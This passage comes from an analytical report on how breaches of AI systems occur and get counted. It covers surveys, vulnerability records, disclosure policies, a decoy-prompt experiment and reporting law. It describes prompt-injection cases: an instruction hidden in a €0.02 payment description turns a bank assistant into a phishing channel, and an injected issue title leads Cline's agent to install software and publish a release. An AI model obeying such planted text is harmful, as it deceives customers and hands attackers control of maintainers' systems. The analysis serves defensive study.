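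The other side replies that this can't help enough when an agent has to read untrusted text to do its job. Bunq, a Dutch online bank, has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker sent a customer €0.02 and put an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attack required no dangerous tools, only that the assistant could read payments, some of which come from strangers, and talk to the customer. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells protection for AI agents, but the difficulty they describe is real. David C partly agrees with them. He argues that developers can repair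 an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".

The Cline breach is a good test of both arguments because it probably involved a real intruder and certainly ended in an unauthorised release. Sorting issues only requires an agent to read the issue and the code, add labels and post replies. If Cline had limited its agent to those actions, the injected title could not have made it install anything, and every later step depended on that installation. Cline has reached the same conclusion. It compares its setup to giving every GitHub user the ability to run commands, and says that any future automation will be read-only. The first side is therefore right about the harm that occurred.

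The careless permission setting doesn't by itself make the breach an ordinary lapse, because the model is what let strangers exploit it. A conventional program that sorted issues by keyword could have had the same needless permission for years, and no bug report could have made it use that permission.

The second side is right that some attacks would still have been possible. An attacker could have made the restricted agent post a reply in Cline's name that sent users to a malicious download, since posting replies was part of its job. Even if Cline had removed that ability too, the agent's summaries could have misled the maintainers who read them. But both attacks work only if they also fool a person, and a maintainer who reads a strange summary can check the issue, so the risk is much smaller than that of a stranger getting the publishing keys.

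Access is harder to restrict for Bunq's assistant and Copilot, because they are useful for combining private records with messages that outsiders wrote. Microsoft could close the route by which EchoLeak sent data out, but Copilot would still read the attacker's email and might use it to give the employee a false answer. For systems like these, tight permissions limit the damage but don't prevent the deception. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

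## What do incident counts and surveys say about causes?

The breaches at McHire, Lilli and Cline are well documented because somebody thought each one worth writing up, so they can't show how often each kind of weakness lets intruders in. Nobody seems to have published the list needed to measure that, which would record the entry point of each AI system breach and include breaches regardless of how unusual they were. The existing counts cover breached companies, software flaws, developers' complaints and cloud intrusions in general, and they disagree. Attacks through prompts make up 35% of incidents in one count, while prompt injection is not among the ten most common problems in another.

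### What breached companies reported

The closest thing to such a list is a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. It draws on interviews in 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

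In Cycode's *IBM Cost of Data Breach 2026* (2026), 21% of organisations reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications, up from 13% the year before. Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the share among companies in general is presumably lower. The rise may also be smaller than it looks, because IBM (2025) reported that a further 8% of organisations didn't know whether anyone had compromised their AI systems. If all of those had been compromised, the 2025 share would also have been 21%.

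IBM (2026) names two leading causes of these breaches, at 27% each: compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations that affected AI workloads. SecureWorld also reports 27%, but Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, says attackers got in through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service in "about one in five" affected companies. IBM's own announcement should be the more reliable source. Joos may have used the share of companies that had an AI breach at all, which was one in five.

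The causes look much the same as a year earlier. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that supply chain compromises, a category that included apps, APIs and plug-ins, were the most common cause in 2025, at 30%.

These percentages are based on few cases. If 21% of the 602 organisations had an AI breach, that is about 126 organisations, and 27% of those is 34. Even in a random sample of 126, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, so a cause that IBM ranked lower could be just as common.

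The combined share of the two causes is also unclear. If each organisation named only one cause, the two causes account for 54% of the AI breaches, and IBM's announcement doesn't list the causes of the other 46%. If organisations could name several, some may have named both, and the combined share could be much lower.

"Compromised APIs, applications, or plug-ins" also describes where the intruder got in, not how. The category would include both CodeWall's attack on Lilli, which used SQL injection against a programming interface, and an attack on a plug-in that followed instructions hidden in a web page. Only the cloud misconfigurations are clearly ordinary lapses. IBM's conclusion that many of the breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems is reasonable, but the published figures don't show that most of them did.

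### What the missing access controls prove

The study's most quoted figure is that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls, the rules for who and what may use a model and its data. The 2025 figure was 97%. The drop may be chance, since five percentage points in a group of about 126 organisations is about six organisations.

The finding that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked access controls does not by itself show that missing controls cause breaches, because many other organisations lack them too. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. If controls made no difference, about 60% of the organisations with an AI breach would still have lacked them.

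In a group of 1,000 organisations with the same proportions, 200 would have had an AI breach, if the share is rounded to one in five. Of those, 184 (92%) would have lacked proper controls. Since 600 of the 1,000 would have lacked them, the other 416 must be among the 800 that had no AI breach.

| | AI breach | No AI breach | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access controls | 184 | 416 | 600 |
| With access controls | 16 | 384 | 400 |
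| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92% lacked controls, but so did about 52% of those without one (416 of 800). The gap is still large. Of the organisations without controls, 31% had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with controls.

The 4% is fragile because it represents about ten organisations in the real sample. It also assumes that the 92% and the 40% measure the same thing, which they may not. An organisation whose access controls are not "proper" could count as protected in one figure and unprotected in the other. If only 20% of all organisations had proper controls, 77% of those without an AI breach would lack them, and the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 15.

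Hindsight could make the gap look larger than it is. The organisations described their own controls after the event, and a company that has just had an AI breach has an obvious reason to call its controls inadequate. A company with the same controls and no AI breach might never have looked at them closely. On the other hand, organisations that barely use AI would have few controls on it and little for anyone to attack, which could make controls look less useful than they are.

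Even a perfectly measured gap wouldn't show that missing controls caused the breaches. A company that neglects access controls probably neglects updates and cloud settings too, and any of these might have let the intruder in. The 92% also covers every kind of AI breach. It would include a company whose assistant followed instructions in a malicious email, if that company lacked access controls, whether or not those controls would have stopped the attack. The calculation supports the conclusion that organisations with AI breaches were more likely to report poor controls, but it can't show how many of those breaches better controls would have prevented.

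### Prompt injection in the vote and in the records

OWASP, which ranks web application risks, also publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. The third edition, in August 2026, also used records of what had gone wrong. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort.

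The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the records for one quarter. The project's leaders argued that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of people who work on these systems. Prompt injection ranked first again, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that it would have dropped out of the top ten on the records alone.

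OWASP presumably weighted scores rather than rankings, because averaging the rankings would not have put prompt injection first. Invicti says the vote and the records fully agreed on the disclosure of sensitive information, which finished second. If it was second in both, its average would be 2. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the records, would average 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). If OWASP did weight scores, prompt injection must have been well ahead in the vote. Either way, its first place reflects how much practitioners worry about it.

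Misinformation, meaning wrong or misleading output that people or programs act on, had the opposite result. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the records, and it finished seventh. Misinformation is a serious problem, but a model that invents a flaw in somebody's code has not given an intruder access. Many of the other records describe only vulnerabilities. So although OWASP calls all the records incidents, the ranking can't show what share of breaches began with prompt injection.

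### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP explains the gap as a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes the OWASP report: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

That could be true, but the argument would fit almost any result. A high count would have supported ranking prompt injection first, and OWASP considers the low count compatible with that ranking too.

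It is also hard to reconcile with other views held by OWASP and its commentators. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti calls instructions hidden in images, audio and video a "mostly undefended" route. If attackers are outpacing detection, or some routes are mostly undefended, successful attacks should appear in the records. Developers have also worked hard for many years to prevent older flaws, and those still appear in the databases. For example, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers, is still the most common type in a count of AI-related flaws by the security company Trend Micro.

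The way these databases work may explain more. They mainly list flaws in particular products that the maker can fix. Every current language model is susceptible to prompt injection, and there is no complete fix, so there may be no single flaw to list. A prompt injection attack can also be recorded under another heading. OWASP's ten categories include a technique (prompt injection), a condition that makes attacks worse (excessive agency, giving a model more power than it needs) and a result (disclosure of sensitive information). EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, involved all three to some extent. A classifier limited to one category might well have put it under disclosure.

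Better evidence could separate these explanations. Companies could publish how many injection attempts their systems block and how many succeed, and compare those figures with figures from similar systems that have weaker defences. If OWASP is right, there should be many attempts, and they should succeed much more often against the weaker systems. Someone could also read a few hundred records from the disclosure, supply chain and excessive agency categories and count how many began with an injection. If many did, the low injection count would be partly due to how incidents were classified.

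Scans of public web pages by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues found few serious attack attempts. This counts slightly against OWASP's explanation but doesn't settle the question, because the scans couldn't cover private messages.

### Flaws in AI software

In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at Trend Micro examined 330,239 entries in the main public list of software flaws, known as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). They filtered the entries by keyword, had a language model check the results, and found 6,086 related to AI between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 2,130 came from 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while the total number of CVEs rose 17.9%.

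Graphics processors and other hardware, including their drivers, accounted for 51.4% of the AI-related flaws. These flaws matter to AI companies, which run models on such chips. But people also use graphics processors for games and film editing, so many of these flaws would exist even without language models. Tools and applications for language models accounted for 20.4%, and software for AI agents for 6%. The categories overlap.

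Only 664 of the 6,086 entries, about 11%, specified the type of weakness. Cross-site scripting was the most common, with 62 entries, followed by three types that let an attacker run code or commands on a system, and then missing authorisation, with 28. Prompt injection isn't in the top ten, and the tenth type had 19 entries, so if prompt injection is recorded as its own type, it has at most 19. This agrees with OWASP's records, but OWASP also drew on public vulnerability databases, so if those databases tend to leave out prompt injection, both counts would be affected.

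A CVE count can also understate ordinary lapses. A CVE normally describes a flaw in a product that many people install. McHire's default password and the open storage folders and leaked keys in other cases were mistakes in how a company ran its own service, and these rarely get a CVE entry.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of AI-related CVEs jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google had audited TensorFlow, its machine learning toolkit. Girnus and colleagues rightly call that spike artificial. They read the later growth in reported flaws in language model applications as a sign that attackers are following AI into production, but that growth too may only reflect researchers starting to examine a newer kind of software.

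The developer discussions that Nguyen and colleagues examined provide a partial check on the CVE evidence, because most of them never reach the CVE list. Only 320 of the 312,868 security discussions the researchers collected mentioned a CVE number. In the 753 they read closely, ordinary software and outside tools accounted for 84% of the issues mentioned, or about 80% without the compatibility problems. Problems with prompts and other model inputs accounted for 4% (63 mentions).

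So developers raised ordinary problems far more often in a source that doesn't depend on the CVE list. But the discussions concern open-source projects that Nguyen and colleagues selected in January 2025, before the attacks on Copilot, Comet and Cline. Developers may also say less about problems they can't solve. An outdated library can be updated, but there is no equally simple fix for a model that treats any text it's given as reliable. In the same discussions, the researchers found 369 mentions of solutions for ordinary software but only 33 for models and six for data.

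### How the choice of cases changes the result

Adversa AI's *Top AI Security Incidents* (2025) conflicts most with these counts. It attributes 35.3% of "all documented AI incidents" to attacks through prompts and says that even simple prompts have caused losses of more than $100,000.

The 35.3% figure for prompt attacks seems to be based on only about 17 cases. Adversa describes its report as covering 16 cases, but it also says that 70.6% of incidents involved generative AI, and the smallest group that gives both percentages is 17, with six and twelve cases. Even if the 17 cases had been drawn at random, the true share of prompt attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 59%. Adversa chose its cases for their lessons, and a chatbot that someone talks into a bad deal makes a better lesson than an open database. Some of the cases are not breaches either, since the report also covers unsafe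 outputs and wrong answers from airline chatbots. The report is good evidence that prompt attacks have caused real losses, but the 35.3% figure is almost no use for estimating how common they are.

Google's figures for cloud intrusions in general contain a stranger disagreement. They are relevant because most AI systems run in somebody's cloud, so they suggest how intruders would get in if the model made no difference. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives two sets of figures for the second half of 2025:

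| | Intrusions on Google Cloud | Cloud cases that Mandiant handled |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | 44.5% | 2% |
| Credentials or identity | 27.2% (weak or missing credentials) | 83% (all identity problems) |
| Misconfiguration | 21% | 7% |

Both sets come from the same company and cover the same six months, and both could be accurate. The first covers customers' systems on Google Cloud, where criminals often use automated tools to find unpatched software and mine cryptocurrency. The second covers organisations that called in Mandiant or used its monitoring service. In 73% of those cases the intruders were after data, often phoning employees or using stolen tokens, as in the Drift thefts. "Identity" is also much broader than "weak or missing credentials", because it includes tricking a help desk into resetting a good password.

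The first set also changed sharply within a year. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) reports that in the first half of 2025, weak or missing credentials led with 47.1%, followed by misconfiguration with 29.4%, while software flaws made up 2.9%. Google suggests its safer default settings may have pushed intruders towards software flaws. It also mentions a severe new flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, which criminals exploited within about two days of disclosure.

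A simpler explanation for part of the change may be that attacks on unpatched software increased while intruders kept using weak credentials. Google doesn't say how many intrusions it counted, but the smallest totals that fit its percentages are 34 for the first half of the year and 81 for the second. If those totals are right, break-ins through weak credentials rose from 16 to 22 even though their share fell from 47% to 27%.

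Neither set has a category for prompt injection or separates AI systems from the rest, so Google's figures aren't evidence that AI-specific attacks are rare. They do show that the percentage given for "the main cause" can change by tens of points depending on which victims or months are counted, even when nobody has made a mistake. Percentages for AI systems should vary at least as much, because there are fewer cases to count.

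### What the publishers have to gain

Nearly everyone who publishes these figures sells something related to them. Adversa sells security for AI systems, which is easier to sell if prompts are the main danger. IBM sells tools for controlling access to data and AI, which are easier to sell if 92% of victims lacked such controls. Google points out that the intrusions involved customers' software and not its own infrastructure, and it has an interest in saying so.

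OWASP is a non-profit, but companies that sell AI security sponsor its work on language models. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors along with the list and included statements from several security companies that welcomed it. The sponsorship makes OWASP's result on prompt injection more believable, because sponsors who sell protection against injections gain nothing from a finding that the top risk hardly appears in the records.

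Commercial interest probably affects which figures people hear about more than it affects the figures themselves. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) highlights four numbers, including the cost of model inversion, an unusual attack. It does not highlight the much more ordinary causes most relevant here, at 27% each.

### Common attacks and expensive ones

According to IBM, the most expensive AI incidents were model inversion, which cost an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, which cost $5.89 million. The average for all breaches in the study was $4.99 million. These are costs per incident, so they are consistent with IBM's finding that compromised APIs and cloud misconfigurations were the most common causes.

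Total cost still depends more on frequency here, because the costs per incident are fairly close. If AI breaches through compromised APIs, applications and plug-ins cost the overall average of $4.99 million each, then at 27% of cases they would cost as much in total as prompt injection would at about 23%. IBM's announcement doesn't give prompt injection's share. If it is well below 23%, the ordinary entry points cost companies more overall, even though each incident costs less.

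The averages for the two AI-specific attacks may also be based on very few cases. If a tenth of the 126 organisations suffered prompt injection, the average for that attack would come from about 13 organisations, and one disastrous breach could raise it a lot.

The inversion figure is more puzzling, since no criminal is publicly known to have recovered a company's training data this way. Victims may have kept some cases quiet, but a company would find inversion hard to detect, because the attacker only asks the model questions and leaves few traces. Some organisations may have chosen "inversion" for any incident in which a model revealed private data, including data retrieved from a database.

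Two other costs from the study are easy to mistake for these. IBM's headline figure of about $6 million is for "AI-enabled" breaches, in which attackers used AI, for instance to imitate someone's voice or face. The victims may not have had any AI systems. Joos also reports an average of $5.33 million for incidents "involving AI", against $4.70 million for the rest. Those averages produce the overall $4.99 million only if incidents involving AI make up about 46% of all breaches, more than twice the share aimed at AI models or applications. The $5.33 million must therefore cover a broader group of incidents, so it can't be used as the typical cost of a breach of an AI system.

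### The counts compared

IBM's study is the only large one that starts with organisations that had suffered attacks on their AI systems, so it deserves the most weight on causes, despite its small numbers and vague categories. The counts of flaws and discussions are better evidence about how AI software goes wrong than about how intruders get in.

| Source | Unit counted | Result | Main weakness |
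|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Organisations with a breach aimed at AI, about 126 of 602 | Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins 27%; cloud misconfiguration 27% | Few cases, described by the victims; the largest category doesn't say how the intruder got in |
| OWASP | 6,639 records of flaws and harms | Prompt injection outside the top ten on the records alone | Includes flaws that nobody may have used and wrong answers that involved no intruder |
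| Adversa AI | 16 or 17 selected cases | Attacks through prompts 35.3% | Too few cases, chosen for their lessons |
| Girnus and colleagues | 6,086 published flaws related to AI | 51.4% in graphics processors and other hardware; cross-site scripting the most common known type | Flaws, not breaches; only 11% have a known type |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,525 mentions of issues in 753 discussions | Ordinary software and outside tools 84%; prompts and other model inputs 4% | Open-source projects only; many of the issues are crashes |
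| Google Cloud, customers' systems | Intrusions on Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | Software flaws 44.5%; weak or missing credentials 27.2% | Not specific to AI; no totals |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cases | Cloud incidents at Mandiant's clients, second half of 2025 | Identity problems 83%; software flaws 2% | Not specific to AI; covers only organisations that used Mandiant |

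## How do incidents come to light, and what do the records miss?

A breach of an AI system becomes public when somebody notices it and decides to disclose it. Often that person doesn't know how the intruder got in, or knows and leaves it out. The records therefore miss some breaches and include others without a stated cause.

### From discovery to public record

The McHire and Lilli breaches became public because the people who broke in wanted to explain how they did it. Researchers' disclosures usually give the fullest account of technique, but they cover only what researchers choose to attack. The account may also have a single source. For example, the AI Incident Database based its Lilli entry on CodeWall's own post.

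A flaw in a product that many people install may get a CVE number. For example, the LiteLLM flaw that let in requests with an invalid key is CVE-2026-59822. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers later sending one-character keys to Wiz's decoy servers and asking which models were available. CVE records don't list victims and decoys have no customers, so there can be good evidence that attackers use a flaw without any public record of a company they breached with it.

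Victims' own notices vary a good deal. NEAR AI published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) on 9 November, a day after an intruder was inside its systems. The intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, free software for running models, to run code on one server and then reach others. They downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents, including chat histories. They could also have read prompts as the server processed them. Running code through a server flaw is an old kind of attack, so the notice gives enough detail to classify the breach as an ordinary lapse, even though SGLang exists only to run models.

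Security companies that investigate break-ins sometimes publish more technical detail. Microsoft (2026) traced an attack on a LiteLLM gateway process by process. The intruder's code ran inside the gateway, then searched its settings for the master key, the model providers' keys and the database login.

Regulators can demand answers that reporters can't. Singapore's data protection regulator published its finding that a coding error had exposed the personal data of Bee Cheng Hiang's customers. But it had a reason to investigate only because personal data had leaked, and the theft of a model or a change to a system prompt might not expose any.

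Press reports often start from one of these other sources. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), for example, followed a notice Fireworks had sent its customers the day before. Reporters can make such private notices public, but they can't report the cause of an incident if nobody will disclose it.

### What the incident databases accept

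Several organisations collect these accounts. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, a position paper that they have since updated, compare nine collections as they stood in June 2025. Six of them show how much the contents differ:

| Collection | Entries | What it accepts | Does it record how an attacker got in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | over 4,500 | News and research about AI harms of any kind, including attacks carried out with AI | No. The OECD's reporting format has 29 fields about harm and none about attackers or the weaknesses they used. |
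| AI Incident Database | over 1,000 | Harms that journalists, researchers and users submit, mostly from news reports | Only in broad categories |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Attacks on AI systems, including researchers' exercises | Yes, step by step |
| AVID | 53 | Flaws and failures in AI models, whether or not they concern security | It describes the flaw, whether or not anyone used it. |
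| AIRD | over 2,000 | AI security problems that users submit | It describes the flaw, whether or not anyone used it. |
| huntr | over 1,500 | Flaws in AI software that researchers report for a reward | It describes the flaw, whether or not anyone used it. |

MITRE's ATLAS case studies come closest to recording the details needed to count causes, but there are only 31, and they include exercises in which nobody attacked a real victim. AIRD is the only one of the nine collections that deals solely with AI security. Bieringer and colleagues say it contains few incidents despite its 2,000 entries, presumably because most entries describe flaws rather than incidents. Only one collection, an academic one with 32 entries, accepts anonymous reports, which might encourage companies to admit more.

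One entry in the OECD monitor records a survey about attacks carried out with AI as an incident. A survey isn't an event, and the companies that answered it may have had no AI systems to attack. Someone who used the monitor's total to measure breaches of AI systems would still count the survey as one.

The AI Incident Database's labels can separate harms that an AI caused from harms that a person caused, but they don't show how an attacker got in. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database for attacks that used gradients and found none. Gaps in the database weaken this as evidence that such attacks are rare, because a company that discovered one might have fixed the problem without telling a journalist.

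### Which flaws companies agree to hear about

Whether an incident enters the records also depends on whether the company accepts reports from outsiders. Paradox.ai, for example, had published no contact for security problems. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) took 264 AI companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner and searched the companies' websites and the main platforms that pay researchers for finding flaws. They found no way to report a problem at 96 of the companies (36%).

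The other 168 had at least a security contact, but only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the AI-related text from those 48 into 422 passages, each with one main idea, and labelled them by theme. To check the labels, two of the researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement after correcting for chance.

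The researchers also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

A researcher who finds broken authorisation can therefore expect a company to accept the report, while one who finds a prompt injection can be less sure. That would make AI-specific attacks underrepresented in the records, though probably only modestly. Many of the excluded reports would not describe breaches anyway. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. A policy may also cover AI without mentioning it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company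 still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent.

The sample also leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. Paradox.ai might have qualified, but McDonald's and the hypothetical housing association would not. An early look by Piao and colleagues suggests that smaller companies using ready-made AI have not yet written policies on AI flaws.

The researchers checked whether the policies matched real problems by linking 320 of 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to the end of 2024, to 47 of the companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, safety failures and limitations 25%, and misinformation 15%. Security attacks and systems that lacked capability or robustness together made up 29%. Academic research was much closer to the policies than to the incidents. More than half of the papers on AI security and safety at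 four leading security conferences were about adversarial examples, data poisoning or model extraction.

Companies also lagged behind academic research on model extraction. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, but no company in the sample said it accepted reports of these attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

This mismatch is better evidence about what the database collects than about how often each problem occurs, so it doesn't show that the attacks companies and academics worry about are rare. Misinformation is meant to attract attention, so journalists find it easily, whereas a company can repair a security flaw quietly or never notice the attacker. Piao and colleagues also make this point.

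### Does software disclosure suit AI flaws?

Bieringer and colleagues argue that the existing system for reporting software flaws can't cover attacks on AI without changes. Outsiders can often confirm a flaw in ordinary software by inspecting the code. But AI companies tend to keep their models and data secret, so an outsider may be unable to verify a reported attack or tell whether it threatens other systems.

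Their other main objection is that some flaws have no obvious company to take responsibility for them, because an attack that alters a model's input may work on almost any model that accepts such input. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to oversee reports of AI security incidents and guide the companies affected.

The best reply is that a company should fix a flaw that leaks customers' data whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Piao and colleagues make this argument, although they also present the case against it. Companies already seem to think this way. When their policies described an AI flaw by the security property it broke, such as access to data, they accepted it 91% of the time. The CVE system can also handle at least some prompt injections. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft describes it as an AI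 command injection.

The reply is convincing about repairs, because Microsoft could close the route EchoLeak used to send data out without making every language model resistant to injected text. It is less convincing about counting causes. A report that describes only the result, such as a leak of customers' data, is enough to justify a repair but not to establish whether the attack needed a model. So companies could probably keep their present reporting channels if they added a description of the technique. Weaknesses in the model itself are a harder problem. OpenAI's policy excludes some of them on the grounds that they are not separate flaws it can fix directly, and these may never be recorded.

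### Two million decoy prompts

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer of the security company Dragos, describes an experiment the company began in July 2026. Dragos put fake secrets in about two million prompts and found three breached providers. The experiment didn't depend on what AI companies noticed or chose to disclose.

The fake secrets described in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) included keys to empty cloud accounts, passwords for servers, unique web addresses and references to private code. The researchers put each secret in one prompt, which they sent once to one provider. They controlled the accounts and servers that the secrets pointed to, so they could see any attempt to use a secret.

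Suppose the researchers send an inference provider a prompt containing the only copy of one of these keys. If someone else tries to log in with the key the next day, they must have got it from that prompt. The leak could be at the provider or at any company that handled the prompt on the way, so the researchers may still have to trace the route. One key had passed through a service that was secretly forwarding some of its requests to a marketplace for cheap AI models.

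Three OpenRouter providers didn't know they had intruders until researchers told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July. The researchers had sent some of the stolen decoy prompts under "zero data retention", a setting meant to stop providers from storing prompts. Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly took real customers' prompts too, since the providers processed them alongside the decoys.

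In the largest breach, the researchers sent one provider a couple of hundred cloud keys during a few short periods in late October. The intruder got every request from those periods, including some the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests the intruder was copying requests as they arrived. In some cases within hours, the intruder was testing the keys, searching the decoy accounts for files and passwords, and trying to create new users so that they could return. They also tried to create keys for Amazon's AI service, which would have allowed LLMjacking.

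One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at the same time, because keys from both were in use on a single rented server. On 1 November this attacker started using ARTEX, an AI security-testing tool, but only to check that the keys still worked.

How the intruders got into the three providers is unknown. A used key shows that somebody read a prompt, and sometimes roughly where, but not whether they got in with a stolen password, through an unpatched flaw or by fooling an agent. In the largest breach, some of the stolen requests never reached a model, so the copying evidently didn't need one. That makes an ordinary entry point somewhat more likely, but it isn't enough to classify the breach.

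The experiment also can't provide a breach rate. The three breaches are a minimum, because an intruder who reads prompts without trying the secrets in them sets off no alarm. The method is therefore much better at catching intruders looking for keys than those looking for a company's plans.

Some of the leaks Dragos found involved no break-in. Sellers on the marketplace offered models at the lowest prices and kept buyers' prompts. Several appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and one in France typed in stolen passwords by hand. When the researchers sent prompts containing planted web addresses to a Chinese AI lab's models, the lab's systems visited the addresses from more than half of the prompts. Somebody posted one planted address in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

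A visit to a web address is weaker evidence than an attempted login, because security software often checks links automatically. Dragos hasn't named the lab. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's report on 24 November. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and visited a number of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. It said it had stopped this on the routes it had identified and had found no other disclosure to outsiders. Such automatic checks would explain many visits, but not somebody posting a link in a workplace chat weeks later.

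OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many inference providers, acted within days. On 22 November it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It told affected customers directly and said that some of the affected providers had published nothing. By 1 December OpenRouter still hadn't named the three it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). They may not be the three that Dragos found breached. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, repeats unconfirmed names for the removed providers, and Together AI, which has admitted a leak, isn't among them.

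Together AI did publish a cause. Its AI coding agent put a credential in a public code repository, Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. The credential opened a private store of customers' prompts, collected for testing on a few days in June and July. An outsider downloaded the prompts, including five of the researchers' decoys, and tested secrets found there, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. The last of the main collection dates, 14 July, fits the start of Dragos's earliest breach, but it's unclear whether they are the same incident.

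Under the sorting rule, the Together AI breach is an ordinary lapse. An AI agent leaked the key, but an intruder could have used it in the same way if a person had leaked it.

### What the law requires companies to report

Laws could fill some of these gaps by making companies report breaches they would rather keep quiet. But as of December 2026, the reporting duties most relevant to AI systems mainly concern who was harmed, and they rarely require a company to tell the public how the intruder got in.

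Data-breach laws cover the most cases. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must notify its regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, and, where possible, give rough numbers of people and records affected. The company must also keep a record of the facts, which the regulator can inspect. The regulator may therefore learn the technique used, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. California requires companies to give affected residents a general description of what happened, and a sentence about "unauthorised access" might well be enough.

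These laws apply only to personal data. If an intruder had rewritten Lilli's system prompts without reading anyone's records, the laws might not have required McKinsey to report it, even though the effects on its clients could have been serious.

The EU's AI Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Bieringer and colleagues object that the definition therefore covers the harm but not the security failure behind it.

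A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, and to analyse the root cause. The analysis would probably reveal the attacker's technique to the AI Office, but not to the public.

A wider reporting duty in the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. This duty also depends on the harm, so a company might not have to report a breach even if its cause was interesting.

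California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights were stolen might therefore not have to report the theft on that ground.

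A report under California's SB 53 must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, which need not include the technique. California exempts these reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without companies' names. Many of the breaches described so far would fall outside the law because they happened at companies that run other developers' models or build applications on them.

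### Which way the gaps push the answer

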